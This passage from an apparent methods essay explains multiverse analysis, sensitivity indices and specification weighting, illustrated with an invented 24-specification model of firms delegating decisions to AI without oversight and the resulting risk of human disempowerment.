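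An average over seeds can hide important differences in outcomes. If people always keep half of their influence in one model, and have an equal chance of keeping all or none of it in another, both models have the same average. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) therefore treats the result of each specification as a distribution instead of a single number.

The number of seeds depends on how noisy the model is. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe a method called consistency analysis. The modeller produces 20 batches of $n$ runs each and compares the batches using

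$$A = P(X_B > X_C) + 0.5\,P(X_B = X_C),$$

where $X_B$ and $X_C$ are results drawn at random from two different batches. If the batches are alike, $A$ is 0.5. The modeller increases $n$ until $A$ differs from 0.5 by no more than 0.06, a conventional limit that Hamis and colleagues advise modellers not to adopt blindly. Another approach is to let a program handle the repetition. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) uses MultiVeStA, which runs a simulator repeatedly, attaches statistical guarantees to the results, and can compare variants of a model.

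Some runs will crash, freeze or fail to converge. When Linde and colleagues reanalysed another study, on how much news outlets around the world report on China, some of their 144 specifications froze during fitting, all of which used the same type of regression. They then fitted every specification ten times, and each succeeded at least five times. Without the repeats, a reader might have concluded that the specifications that froze were unusable, when the failures were partly due to chance.

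In the classroom study, Linde and colleagues counted a network model as failed if it returned an error or ran for more than 120 seconds, among other criteria. The slowest model in their reproduction of the original study took 33.7 seconds. Between 3 and 12 of the 34 classrooms remained usable, depending on the specification. The original study had reported that children who behave more helpfully have more friendships, and only 5 of the 324 specifications failed to support this clearly. All five were among those with just three or four usable classrooms. Model failures had left them with too little data for a clear result, so they don't show that helpfulness is unrelated to friendship.

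Failed runs could especially distort the results of a disempowerment model, because the program may crash precisely when human influence approaches zero and some other quantity explodes. Suppose that 9 of 24 specifications end in disempowerment, 10 do not, and 5 crash. Dropping the crashed ones gives a disempowerment share of 9/19, or 47%. With all 24 counted, the share is 38% if none of the five would have ended in disempowerment and 58% if all of them would have. The paper should report the range from 38% to 58% and list the five failures.

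### The computing load

Eight modelling choices with three options each give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ specifications, or 656,100 runs with 100 seeds for each. If a run takes one second, a single processor needs about a week. If it takes a minute, the processor needs 15 months, but the runs are independent, so 100 processors could finish in under five days. A ninth choice with three options would triple the number of runs and the computing time.

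When the full set is too large, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random sample of a few thousand specifications. Even 1,000 of the 6,561 would usually estimate the share to within about three percentage points. Low-Choy and colleagues describe more selective designs, including changing one factor at a time from a starting model. With eight three-option choices, that takes 17 specifications, or 1,700 runs, but it can't detect outcomes that need two changes at once. Linde and colleagues prefer to examine a few important combinations, which they say the modeller should register in advance because deciding what is important is another choice that can affect the result.

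Somebody also has to write the code for all these variants, though AI agents may reduce this work considerably. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents taking competing research perspectives produced more than 6,000 specifications for a question about immigration and welfare, and 4,392 remained after quality control and review. Writing alternative equations for a simulation differs from writing alternative regressions, but the finance and immigration projects suggest that labour is no longer a strong reason to publish only one model.

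### Outcome classes in a multiverse of 3,072 analyses

Cassee and Feldt provide a good example of how to report the results. They reanalysed an earlier study, co-written by Cassee, of 685 software projects that had adopted continuous integration, a practice in which a program automatically tests each change to the code. The earlier study compared trends before and after adoption and found that developers discussed each other's code less a year later but made the same number of changes during code review.

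The reanalysis covered nine decisions, such as how long each time period should be, how many periods to include, and how much data to skip around the date of adoption. Cassee and Feldt ran 3,072 combinations, which they call universes, and sorted each into one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Universes |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | Every time-related effect has the same sign and significance as in the original | 6 |
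| Unconfirmed | At least one of the original claims loses its support | About a third |
| Opposite | At least one effect reverses, or becomes significant where the original found nothing | About a third |
| Model-fit failure | The software could not fit at least one of the four models | About a third |

Reporting all four classes is much more informative than reporting only that 0.2% replicated. A universe that contradicts the original study is a more serious problem for it than one whose evidence is too weak, and a universe that produces no estimate is a different kind of result. Cassee and Feldt include the failures partly because researchers don't normally publish them. If they had left out that third, readers would not know how often a reasonable-looking analysis can't be completed.

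The figure of six also depends on a strict rule. Each universe contains four models with three time-related effects each, and all twelve effects have to match. Each universe takes the class of its worst model, so one failed model lowers the class of the whole universe even when the other three replicate. Taken separately, the two findings about communication replicated in roughly 20% of universes. The label "opposite" is also broad, since it includes cases where the original found no effect and the new analysis finds one.

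The options in Cassee and Feldt's tables multiply to 4,608, not 3,072, so a reader can't rebuild the set from the tables alone. All six full replications used 45-day periods, whereas the original study used 30-day periods. Apparently no universe with the original period length reproduced all the original findings, which is a reason for anyone copying the method to check the baseline before running the alternatives.

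Period length was the most influential decision. Changing it alone changed the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases, but none of the earlier studies that Cassee and Feldt reviewed had explained its choice of period length. Even rounding the numbers differently changed the outcome in 2% of cases.

For a disempowerment model, suitable classes would be disempowerment, partial loss of influence, influence retained, no settled outcome by the end of the run, and failed run.

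### A worked example with 24 specifications

The following model is an invention for illustration and makes no claim to be realistic. Let $x$ be the share of decisions that firms delegate to AI without oversight. It changes over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[\,p\,c(x) - l(x)\,].$$

Firms save the oversight cost $c$ when they stop checking. Competition $p$ determines how strongly that saving pushes others to do the same, and institutions impose a penalty $l$ on unchecked decisions. The factor $x(1-x)$ slows change when almost none or almost all decisions go unchecked, the same pattern that occurs when firms learn by imitating each other.

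| Modelling choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Competition, $p$ | Weak (1) or strong (2) |
| Oversight cost, $c$ | Constant (1), falling ($1.5 - x$) or rising ($0.5 + x$) |
| Institutional penalty, $l$ | None (0), fixed (1.5), responsive ($3x$) or eroding ($3(1-x)$) |

This gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 specifications, none of which contradicts itself. All three cost curves equal 1 when $x$ is 0.5, and all three penalties equal 1.5 there, so the options within each group differ in shape but not in typical size. $x$ starts at 0.1, and a specification counts as disempowerment if $x$ is above 0.9 in the long run.

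Because $x(1-x)$ is positive between 0 and 1, the sign of the bracket determines whether $x$ rises or falls, and no simulation is needed. With strong competition, constant cost and a responsive penalty, the bracket is $2 - 3x$. It starts at 1.7, so $x$ rises to two thirds, where the bracket is zero, and stays there. With an eroding penalty instead, the bracket is $3x - 1$, which is negative at the start, so $x$ falls to zero. If $x$ had started above one third, the *tipping point*, it would have risen to 1.

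The table lists all 24 specifications, sorted by result. The first column, read downwards, is the specification curve, and the next three columns are the grid that normally appears below the curve.

| Long-run $x$ | Competition | Oversight cost | Penalty | Bracket | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak | Constant | Fixed | $-0.5$ | |
| 0 | Weak | Falling | Fixed | $-x$ | |
| 0 | Weak | Rising | Fixed | $x - 1$ | |
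| 0 | Weak | Constant | Eroding | $3x - 2$ | 0.67 |
| 0 | Weak | Falling | Eroding | $2x - 1.5$ | 0.75 |
| 0 | Weak | Rising | Eroding | $4x - 2.5$ | 0.63 |
| 0 | Strong | Constant | Eroding | $3x - 1$ | 0.33 |
| 0 | Strong | Rising | Fixed | $2x - 0.5$ | 0.25 |
| 0 | Strong | Rising | Eroding | $5x - 2$ | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | Weak | Rising | Responsive | $0.5 - 2x$ | |
| 0.33 | Weak | Constant | Responsive | $1 - 3x$ | |
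| 0.38 | Weak | Falling | Responsive | $1.5 - 4x$ | |
| 0.60 | Strong | Falling | Responsive | $3 - 5x$ | |
| 0.67 | Strong | Constant | Responsive | $2 - 3x$ | |
| 0.75 | Strong | Falling | Fixed | $1.5 - 2x$ | |
| 1 | Weak | Constant | None | $1$ | |
| 1 | Weak | Falling | None | $1.5 - x$ | |
| 1 | Weak | Rising | None | $0.5 + x$ | |
| 1 | Strong | Constant | None | $2$ | |
| 1 | Strong | Falling | None | $3 - 2x$ | |
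| 1 | Strong | Rising | None | $1 + 2x$ | |
| 1 | Strong | Constant | Fixed | $0.5$ | |
| 1 | Strong | Falling | Eroding | $x$ | |
| 1 | Strong | Rising | Responsive | $1 - x$ | |

Of the 24 specifications, nine end in disempowerment, nine return to full oversight, and six settle in between. The specification share is 9/24, or 38%. The nine that end in disempowerment include all six specifications without a penalty, as expected, because those six have nothing to counteract the loss of oversight. The other three all have strong competition, but each has a different cost curve and penalty.

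Two of those three would be easy to miss. A modeller who started from weak competition, constant cost and a fixed penalty, and then changed one choice at a time, would run seven specifications and find disempowerment in two, after removing the penalty or strengthening competition. That modeller would never see that responsive institutions fail when competition is strong and oversight gets more expensive as delegation spreads. (Variance indices can measure such joint effects.)

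The share also depends on settings outside the 24 specifications.

| Setting changed | Specification share |
|---|---|
| None | 9/24 |
| Start at 0.5 | 12/24 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 12/24 |
| Start and threshold both at 0.5 | 15/24 |
| Penalties 10% higher | 7/24 |
| Penalties 10% lower | 9/24 |
| Measurement at time 10 instead of the long run | 7/24 |

Moving the start later, to 0.5, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 each add a different three specifications. The later start adds those with tipping points of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40, because unchecked delegation is now common enough at the start to spread. The lower threshold adds those that settle at 0.60, 0.67 and 0.75, whose outcomes are unchanged but now meet the definition. Two papers could both report a share of 50% and classify six specifications differently, so the share should always come with a list of the specifications it counts.

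The two settings that give 7/24 remove the same two specifications: strong competition with falling cost and an eroding penalty, and strong competition with rising cost and a responsive penalty. In the base case, the pressure to delegate only just exceeds the penalty in both, and raising the penalties by a little under 4% is enough to reverse both results. Both are also slow, with $x$ taking about 13 units of time to reach 0.9. At time 10, $x$ is 0.48 in one and 0.86 in the other and is still rising, so a careful modeller would class both as "no settled outcome" and not as safe.

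A defender of the share could add the starting value and the threshold to the multiverse. That makes 96 specifications, of which 9 + 12 + 12 + 15 = 48, or half, end in disempowerment. This share is hard to interpret because it mixes a claim about the world (the starting value) with a definition of "disempowerment" (the threshold). A separate share for each threshold would be clearer. Dropping, duplicating or weighting options would change the share again.

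If a model uses random seeds, the modeller must also decide how many runs have to end in disempowerment for a specification to count. Suppose the starting value is unknown and each seed draws it uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The result changes from seed to seed in only three of the 24 specifications, all with strong competition. Disempowerment follows in about 33% of runs with constant cost and an eroding penalty, 50% with rising cost and a fixed penalty, and 20% with rising cost and an eroding penalty. The average over all runs is 42%. If one run ending in disempowerment is enough to count a specification, the share is 12/24. If more than half of the runs must end that way, the share is 9/24 or 10/24, depending on the random draws, because one specification has a probability of exactly 50%. A modeller who picks the rule after seeing these numbers regains some of the freedom that the multiverse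 was supposed to remove.

### A substitute for the joint test

The joint test from the hurricane study can't be used here because the 24 specifications have no data to shuffle. The software guide *Inference with specification curve analysis* describes a version without shuffling. It subtracts each specification's estimated effect from the observed outcomes to produce data in which the effect is zero, so it also needs observations.

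Switching off the mechanism of interest is a poor substitute for the test. If $p$ is zero, no specification ends in disempowerment, so comparing 9/24 with zero only confirms that the equation contains the competition term the modeller put there.

A better substitute is to run the same multiverse on an earlier wave of automation whose outcome is known. The modeller measures the starting conditions, such as the strength of competition and the initial share of unchecked decisions, and compares each specification's prediction with what happened. In an invented example, competition was strong, and the share of unchecked decisions started at 10% and levelled off at about two thirds. Of the 12 specifications with strong competition, three come within 0.1 of that result, six predict that oversight disappears completely, and three predict that it returns completely. Because nine of the 12 are wrong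 about the past, their combined result for the future would deserve little confidence.

A single case can't show whether three correct predictions out of 12 is better than luck. With several cases, the shuffling test becomes possible again. The modeller scores every specification on every case, then reassigns the known outcomes to the wrong cases and scores the specifications again. If the multiverse contains real information about delegation, the correct pairing should score higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. The test needs more than a few cases, with different conditions and outcomes. Three cases can be paired with three outcomes in only six ways, so the lowest possible p-value is .17. Five cases allow 120 pairings and a p-value as low as .008.

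Artificial cases are easier to obtain. Cassee and Feldt recommend testing analysis methods on simulated data with a known effect. The equivalent here would be to build a detailed artificial economy, give the simple models data from only its early years, and count how many predict how it ends. This would show whether the simple models leave out something essential, but somebody would also have to choose the artificial economy's assumptions.

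The historical test has its own weakness because modellers usually know how the past turned out and may choose options that fit. A partial remedy, based on the finance project's rule against reading critiques and replications, is to keep the people who write the options from knowing which cases will test them. A harder problem is that no earlier wave of automation ended with people permanently losing their influence over society. Modellers can therefore use history to test their equations for how delegation spreads, but not for how widespread delegation leads to a loss of influence that people can't reverse.

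## The case for measuring which choices drive the result

If 9 of 24 specifications end in disempowerment, a reader needs to know which modelling choices led to those nine results to decide what to investigate next. All nine might share one assumption about institutions, or they might come from particular combinations of competition and oversight cost. Andrea Saltelli, Arnald Puy and their co-authors argue that modellers should find this out by dividing the variation in the results among the choices that produced it. They call this "modelling of the modelling process".

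*The universe of uncertainty that didn't hide* (Saltelli, Breznau and colleagues, 2025) extends global sensitivity analysis, which modellers have mostly used to study uncertain numbers, to the decisions a modeller makes while building the model. Each decision becomes a switch, and the runs cover many combinations of settings, as in a multiverse analysis. Saltelli's 2024 blog post *Analytic flexibility* treats the two names as close to interchangeable and recommends such simulations as an alternative or complement to having dozens of teams analyse the same data. The disagreement is about what to report from the runs.

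### First-order and total indices

Let $Y$ be 1 if a specification ends in disempowerment and 0 if it doesn't, and let $X_i$ be one of the modelling choices. All 24 specifications count equally, so the variance of $Y$ is $\frac{9}{24} \times \frac{15}{24} = \frac{15}{64}$. The *first-order index* of a choice is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To calculate it, the modeller averages the results for each option, takes the variance of those averages, and divides by the variance of all the results. Saltelli and Lachi (2025) explain it in *Modelling of the Modelling Process for Sustainable Development* as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller could fix that one choice.

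| Modelling choice | Specifications ending in disempowerment, by option |
|---|---|
| Institutional penalty | None 6 of 6, fixed 1 of 6, responsive 1 of 6, eroding 1 of 6 |
| Competition | Weak 3 of 12, strong 6 of 12 |
| Oversight cost | Constant 3 of 8, falling 3 of 8, rising 3 of 8 |

For competition, the averages are 1/4 and 1/2. Each is 1/8 away from the overall average of 3/8, so their variance is 1/64. Dividing this by the total variance of 15/64 gives a first-order index of 1/15. The same calculation gives 5/9 for institutions. Oversight cost has an index of 0 because its three averages are equal.

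The *total index* also includes the effects a choice has in combination with others:

$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the choices except $X_i$. The modeller holds these other choices fixed, measures the variance of the result when only $X_i$ changes, and averages this over every way of fixing the others. For oversight cost, the other choices can be fixed in eight ways, since competition has two options and the penalty has four. In five of them, the cost curve makes no difference. In the other three, exactly one of the three curves leads to disempowerment, so the variance is 2/9. The average over all eight is $\frac{3}{8} \times \frac{2}{9} = \frac{1}{12}$, and dividing by the total variance, 15/64, gives 16/45.

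| Modelling choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional penalty | 5/9 (56%) | 14/15 (93%) |
| Competition | 1/15 (7%) | 4/15 (27%) |
| Oversight cost | 0 | 16/45 (36%) |

The first-order indices add up to 62%, and interactions account for the remaining 38%. The interaction between institutions and oversight cost contributes 18 percentage points, the interaction among all three choices contributes another 18, and the interaction between institutions and competition contributes 2. The total indices add up to 156% because each interaction is counted once for every choice involved in it.

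### A choice with no effect on average

Oversight cost has no first-order effect because each cost curve is dangerous against a different penalty, so the differences cancel out in the averages. All three cases need strong competition, which doubles the pressure to save on checking. With a constant cost, the pressure is always 2, which exceeds the fixed penalty of 1.5. With a falling cost, checking is most expensive at the start, when the eroding penalty is also strongest, and the pressure just exceeds the penalty (2.8 against 2.7). With a rising cost, the pressure stays above the responsive penalty all the way to full delegation. In a country with strong competition and a responsive regulator, therefore, the outcome depends on the shape of the cost curve.

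The modeller who changed one choice at a time in the previous section missed two of these three cases, and would have missed the effect of oversight cost entirely from most other starting points. Changing the cost curve alone never changes the outcome in the 12 specifications with weak competition or the three that combine strong competition with no penalty. A modeller who started from any of these 15 specifications, out of 24, would conclude that the shape of the cost curve doesn't matter. A zero first-order index can give the same false impression. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, note that a total index of zero means the result is independent of the choice, whereas a first-order index of zero does not.

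Saltelli and Lachi use a teaching example to show how much structural choices can add to the variance. The United Nations' Human Development Index added its wealth, health and education components until 2010 and has multiplied them since. Saltelli and Lachi drew three random inputs between 0 and 1 and took the cube root of either their sum or their product. The variance of the result was 0.019 for the sum and 0.038 for the product. When a switch could select any of eight mixtures of adding and multiplying, the variance rose to 0.072, and the switch accounted for most of it.

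Part of that effect comes from scale. With these inputs, the version that only adds averages about 1.13 and the version that only multiplies averages about 0.42, so switching between them would change the result even if the inputs never varied. Modellers who compare structural options should first make their typical outputs similar in size, as in the 24-specification example.

### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

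Much of the argument about interactions concerns a study of immigration, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). In it, 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data covered 31 countries and up to five survey waves between 1985 and 2016. Each team submitted a plan before running its analysis. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody had a reason to look for a striking result.

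The teams submitted 1,261 models, no two of them identical, and their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues identified 166 distinct decisions behind the models and tested whether the 107 made by at least three teams explained the differences between estimates. More than 95% of the variance remained unexplained. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained very little of it either.

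Breznau later joined a reanalysis of the study by Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025), *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*. They converted the teams' options into 14 switches, which allow about 2.7 million models, and ran a sample of 8,192 combinations. The estimated effects ranged from −2 to 4, compared with −0.57 to 1.30 among the teams. The selection of countries alone explained about 23% of the variance in the estimates (its first-order index), and the choice of outcome variable alone explained about 7%. Interactions between choices explained the remaining 70%, of which four pairs contributed 18 percentage points. Saltelli and colleagues attribute the other 52 to combinations of three or more choices. Six of the switches, including those for respondents' age, education and gender, had no influence.

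Saltelli and colleagues conclude that Breznau's group had little chance of finding the key decisions, because it looked almost exclusively for the effects of single choices. The teams had spent about 3,138 hours on the work. A sensitivity analysis run beforehand takes a few days on an ordinary laptop, and Saltelli and colleagues want funding agencies to require one before funding a study with many teams.

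The reanalysis makes interactions a plausible explanation for the missing 95%, but doesn't prove that they explain it. In the simulation, the switch settings determine each estimate, so single effects and interactions must account for essentially all the variance between estimates. Real teams can also make decisions that nobody codes, and Saltelli and colleagues did not test their interactions on the estimates the teams submitted. The original study looked for interactions, but with 107 coded decisions and only 87 team-level cases, it could keep very few terms. The 52% is also a remainder, and Saltelli and colleagues report only the pairs that stood out from the approximation error, so some of it may come from weaker pairs.

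The wider range of estimates needs similar caution. The simulation excluded variables that caused computational failures, but nobody checked whether a researcher would defend each sampled combination, so some of the most extreme estimates may come from models that no team would have submitted.

### 396 million regressions on the welfare state

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran an even larger test in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, which covered democratisation, trust in institutions, regional public services and the generosity of welfare states. For welfare states, they combined 18 factors that earlier research had linked to generosity into 262,143 sets of explanatory variables. They tested each set with every combination of seven samples of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of adjusting for differences between countries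 and years, and three types of standard error. That made 396,360,216 regressions. Most of the 18 factors were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and almost all had many significant estimates in both directions.

To find out which choices were responsible, Ganslmeier and Vlandas used three methods. In the simplest, they picked a model at random, changed one choice, and checked whether the result moved between "significantly positive", "significantly negative" and "not significant". They repeated this 50,000 times for each type of choice. They also trained a logistic regression and a neural network to predict the class of a result from the choices behind it. In all three methods, the sample and the measure of the outcome mattered more than the control variables, which are what most robustness checks vary.

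Removing models with strongly correlated variables, or keeping only the 10% that fitted best, hardly changed how much the results disagreed. Results were more stable for trust in institutions, where the survey sample was much larger. Ganslmeier and Vlandas caution that their four topics may not represent the social sciences in general, and all four analyses use observational data.

Changing one choice from a random starting point also works on the 24 specifications. Switching to a different institutional option changes the outcome 58% of the time. Switching the competition or oversight-cost option changes it 25% of the time, although the total index is 27% for competition and 36% for oversight cost. The indices differ because the total index also depends on the number of options. It depends on how often two options drawn at random give different results, and the two draws can land on the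 same option. This happens half the time with two competition options, but a third of the time with three cost curves. A modeller could therefore raise a choice's total index by listing more options for it, even if switching between them changed the outcome no more often.

### The DECIDE framework

Researchers who want to rank the choices in a multiverse often fit a regression that predicts each result from the options behind it, then compare the coefficients. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) show in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* that this can produce a badly wrong ranking. They constructed eight specifications from three yes-or-no choices. Switching either of the first two always changes a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the other. Switching the third always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. A regression without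 interaction terms gives the first two choices no importance and ranks the third first. Several methods based on random forests, a machine-learning technique, also ranked the third first.

Their alternative, DECIDE, works directly on the results. For each choice it collects the specifications that are identical in every other respect, measures the spread within each group, and summarises those spreads:

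$$\mathrm{DECIDE}_{total}(i) = \Lambda\,\bigl(\Phi\,(\text{results when only choice } i \text{ varies})\bigr).$$

$\Phi$ can be any measure of spread, and $\Lambda$ any way of summarising across groups. If $\Phi$ is the variance and $\Lambda$ is the mean, dividing the result by the overall variance gives the total index. Summarising first and then measuring the spread gives the first-order index.

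Rewolinski and colleagues applied DECIDE to the 1,728 specifications of the hurricane study. The type of regression (total importance 2.251) and the treatment of the deadliest storms (1.714) mattered most, much as Krähmer and Young had found. The choice between measuring storm damage in dollars and in the logarithm of dollars came third (1.035), but its main effect was only 0.001. An analyst who compared the average estimate under each scale would have concluded that the scale didn't matter, as with oversight cost in the 24-specification example. The ordinary regression explained only about half the variance in the hurricane results.

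Nobody knows the true importance of each choice in a real multiverse, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested the stability of the rankings instead, though a stable ranking could still be wrong. They fixed one choice at a time and checked whether the ranking of the others held. On the hurricane data, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.86 for DECIDE's total importance and 0.69 for regression. A random-forest method that includes interactions scored 0.85, so most of DECIDE's gain over regression seems to come from including interactions, which other methods can also do.

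DECIDE also has a worst-case version, which takes the largest change a choice can cause anywhere in the multiverse. Rewolinski and colleagues built an artificial multiverse of 4,096 specifications in which one of 12 choices causes a large failure, but only in the 32 specifications where six other choices have particular settings. That choice ranks last by average importance and first by worst case. People who worry about a rare but irreversible loss of human influence may care more about the worst-case ranking. But that ranking needs a graded outcome, because when the only possible results are disempowerment or no disempowerment, every choice that ever changes the outcome scores 1, as all three do in the example.

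Disempowerment models will often have choices that apply only in some specifications. A regulator's response time, for instance, is meaningless in a model without a regulator. DECIDE calculates the importance of such a choice only where it applies, and reports how much of the multiverse that covers. The standard indices are harder to interpret here because they assume that the modeller can vary each choice independently.

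### The Garbage Can Model

The studies above concern data analysis or artificial examples. Borgonovo and colleagues applied the same indices to a simulation of how organisations make decisions, which is much closer to a model of disempowerment. It simulates the Garbage Can Model, a 1972 description of organisations in which people, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move independently. In the simulation, all four move at random on a grid. If people meet a solution and an opportunity in a cell with no problem, they make a decision that solves nothing. If the cell also contains a problem, they can resolve it when their ability and the quality of the solution are high enough. Otherwise they remain stuck until another opportunity arrives and takes the hardest problem away.

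Borgonovo and colleagues varied three structural choices and seven numerical parameters. The structural choices were whether people, solutions and problems could each access every opportunity or only those their rank in a hierarchy allowed. They ran all 11,664 combinations, each with 100 random seeds. On average, only 10.3% of decisions resolved a problem.

The structure of access to problems had the largest influence on that percentage, ahead of every numerical parameter, even when Borgonovo and colleagues widened the parameter ranges. The number of opportunities to decide had the second-highest total index but a low first-order index.

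They also tested two general claims. The first was that a hierarchy of problems reduces the share of decisions that resolve anything, and no scenario showed a statistically significant exception. The second was that more opportunities to decide increase that share, which was false in 26.5% of scenarios. That figure alone doesn't show the pattern in the exceptions. More opportunities always helped when there was a hierarchy of problems, but they helped in only 47% of scenarios with free access.

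Changing one element at a time would also have led to the bad advice to let both problems and solutions circulate freely. The best combination had a hierarchy for people and solutions, free access for problems, and few opportunities to decide. If the modellers had varied only the numerical parameters, as most users of such simulations do, they would have missed the strongest interactions.

### How the indices depend on the list of options

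Defenders of the share can reply that the indices don't show whether the conclusion holds. Reversing every outcome in the 24 specifications would raise the number that end in disempowerment from 9 to 15, but leave the variance and every index unchanged. If all 24 ended in disempowerment, the variance would be zero and the indices would be undefined, even though this is the result people would most want to know.

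The indices also depend on which options the modeller lists and how the modeller defines the outcome. The table shows the first-order index and then the total index, recalculated for two changes to the example.

| Version of the example | Institutional penalty | Competition | Oversight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 specifications, disempowerment or not | 56%, 93% | 7%, 27% | 0%, 36% |
| Without the "no penalty" option (18 specifications) | 0%, 80% | 20%, 60% | 0%, 80% |
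| All 24, using the long-run share of unchecked decisions | 52%, 81% | 15%, 35% | 3%, 28% |

Removing the no-penalty option reduces the first-order index of institutions from 56% to zero, because the three remaining penalties each lead to disempowerment in one case out of six. The 56% came entirely from the difference between having a penalty and having none. Using the long-run share of unchecked decisions instead of a yes-or-no outcome ranks competition above oversight cost by total index, reversing their order.

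Supporters of the indices accept much of this. Rewolinski and colleagues list as a limitation that the results depend on the chosen options, and Borgonovo and colleagues call assigning values a critical step in any sensitivity analysis. Saltelli combines the calculations with "sensitivity auditing", which examines the motives and biases of the people who built the model, because no index can measure the effect of an option they left out.

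The share has the same weakness, though, since removing "no penalty" also cuts it from 9/24 to 3/18. A modeller can at least use the indices to decide what evidence to collect. With all 24 specifications, the most useful thing to learn is what kind of penalty institutions impose. If evidence showed that they always impose some penalty, the total index of oversight cost would rise from 36% to 80%. Measuring how the cost of checking changes as delegation spreads would then be as valuable as finding out which of the remaining penalties applies.

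## The case for excluding or weighting specifications

The specification share and the variance indices both count every specification once. This makes sense if the specifications are equally good. Many methodologists think they rarely are, and would drop the weaker ones, give them less weight, or report them separately.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts a researcher's decisions into three types. In a *Type E* decision, theory or evidence suggests that the options are equivalent for practical purposes, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In a *Type N* decision, some options are better justified than others. In a *Type U* decision, nobody knows enough to say whether the options are equivalent or which is better.

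Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that only Type E options belong together in one multiverse. For Type N decisions, they recommend dropping the inferior options, or analysing them separately if they are interesting for another reason. In Type U decisions, researchers can easily mistake not knowing which option is better for knowing that the choice doesn't matter. The choice may matter a great deal, so they recommend exploring the results of each option separately.

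Options can differ in how well they measure something, which effect they estimate, or how precisely they estimate it. One multiverse analysis of teenagers' well-being used more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. A full 25-item questionnaire in that study had a reliability of about .80, meaning about 80% of the variation in scores was signal. Del Giudice and Gangestad put the reliability of a single item at about .14, so there was no reason to expect the short versions to give the same results.

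If a researcher wrongly treats a few decisions as arbitrary, most specifications in the multiverse can be inferior. Suppose there are five such decisions, each with two options, one of which is better. Only one of the 32 specifications, or about 3%, uses the better option throughout. With three options per decision, it is one in 243. An average over all the specifications would then mostly reflect inferior ones.

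Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the problem with simulated data for 300 people, in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of using four biomarkers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01 and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, so a reader would probably have concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression.

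They then justified each option separately, which left two sets of six specifications that differ only in whether they control for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so controlling for it distorts the estimate. The six specifications that leave fatigue out gave estimates between 0.14 and 0.16, all significant. The biomarkers measure inflammation imperfectly, which lowers the estimates. The other six control for fatigue, which would be correct if inflammation caused fatigue and fatigue caused depression. Their estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01.

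Both causal accounts fit the data equally well, so a researcher with only the data couldn't tell which set to believe. But comparing the two small sets shows that the answer depends on the role of fatigue, and a reader couldn't see that from the median of 1,216 estimates.

### One world or several

Which of these types applies to the options in a disempowerment model depends on what the options describe. In the 24-specification example, "no penalty" (no institutions) and "responsive penalty" could be competing descriptions of the same world or descriptions of different worlds.

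If the model is about a single country in a single decade, at most one of the four penalties is right. "No penalty" looks wrong for almost any country with working courts, since firms can already be liable for harmful decisions that nobody checked. On that reading the decision is Type N, and the modeller should drop the "no penalty" option. Someone who expects AI to outpace the courts would call the decision Type U.

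If the model covers many countries and industries, "penalty" and "no penalty" can both be true in different places. Hospitals face strict liability rules, while some online businesses face almost none. Pooling the two options then gives a result that depends on how many cases of each the researcher happened to include, just as it would if the researcher pooled the death rates of patients who took a drug and patients who didn't. Legislators can also change the penalty, so for them a weight on "no penalty" would partly be a forecast of their own decisions. They would learn more from seeing the results for each option separately.

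Modellers may also leave institutions out for simplicity. The race game has no regulator, presumably because Fernández Domingos and Han wanted to study competition by itself. A specification with no penalty shows the effects of unopposed competition, but not what would happen in a society with courts. An option's presence in a published model therefore doesn't show that anyone believes it describes the world.

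Oversight cost is closer to a pure Type U decision. Falling and rising costs both have a plausible mechanism, and the choice can reverse the outcome. Even two versions of the same mechanism may not be equivalent. The falling curve in the example is $1.5 - x$, where $x$ is the share of unchecked decisions. The curve $1.5/(1+x)$ also falls, and has the same values when $x$ is 0 and 0.5. But with strong competition and a fixed penalty, unchecked decisions level off at 75% under the straight line and rise to 100% under the other curve. Replacing the straight line with the other curve raises the count from 9 to 10 of 24. Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest using simulations to find how similar two options must be before the difference stops mattering, and here a simulation would show that the difference matters.

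The choice of the factor $x(1-x)$, which sets the speed of change, is a genuine Type E decision. Replacing it with $x^2(1-x)$ changes how quickly firms stop checking but not where they end up, because the direction depends only on the sign of the bracket. Including both versions of every specification would give 18 of 48, the same share as before.

Outcome measures need the strictest separation, because no evidence could show that one is the true value of another. For example, the membership of decisive coalitions is a different quantity from people's ability to meet basic needs. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* requires all specifications in a multiverse to have the same target quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, results may differ only because the question changed. A modeller using several measures of disempowerment should therefore build a separate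 multiverse for each.

### How the list determines the share

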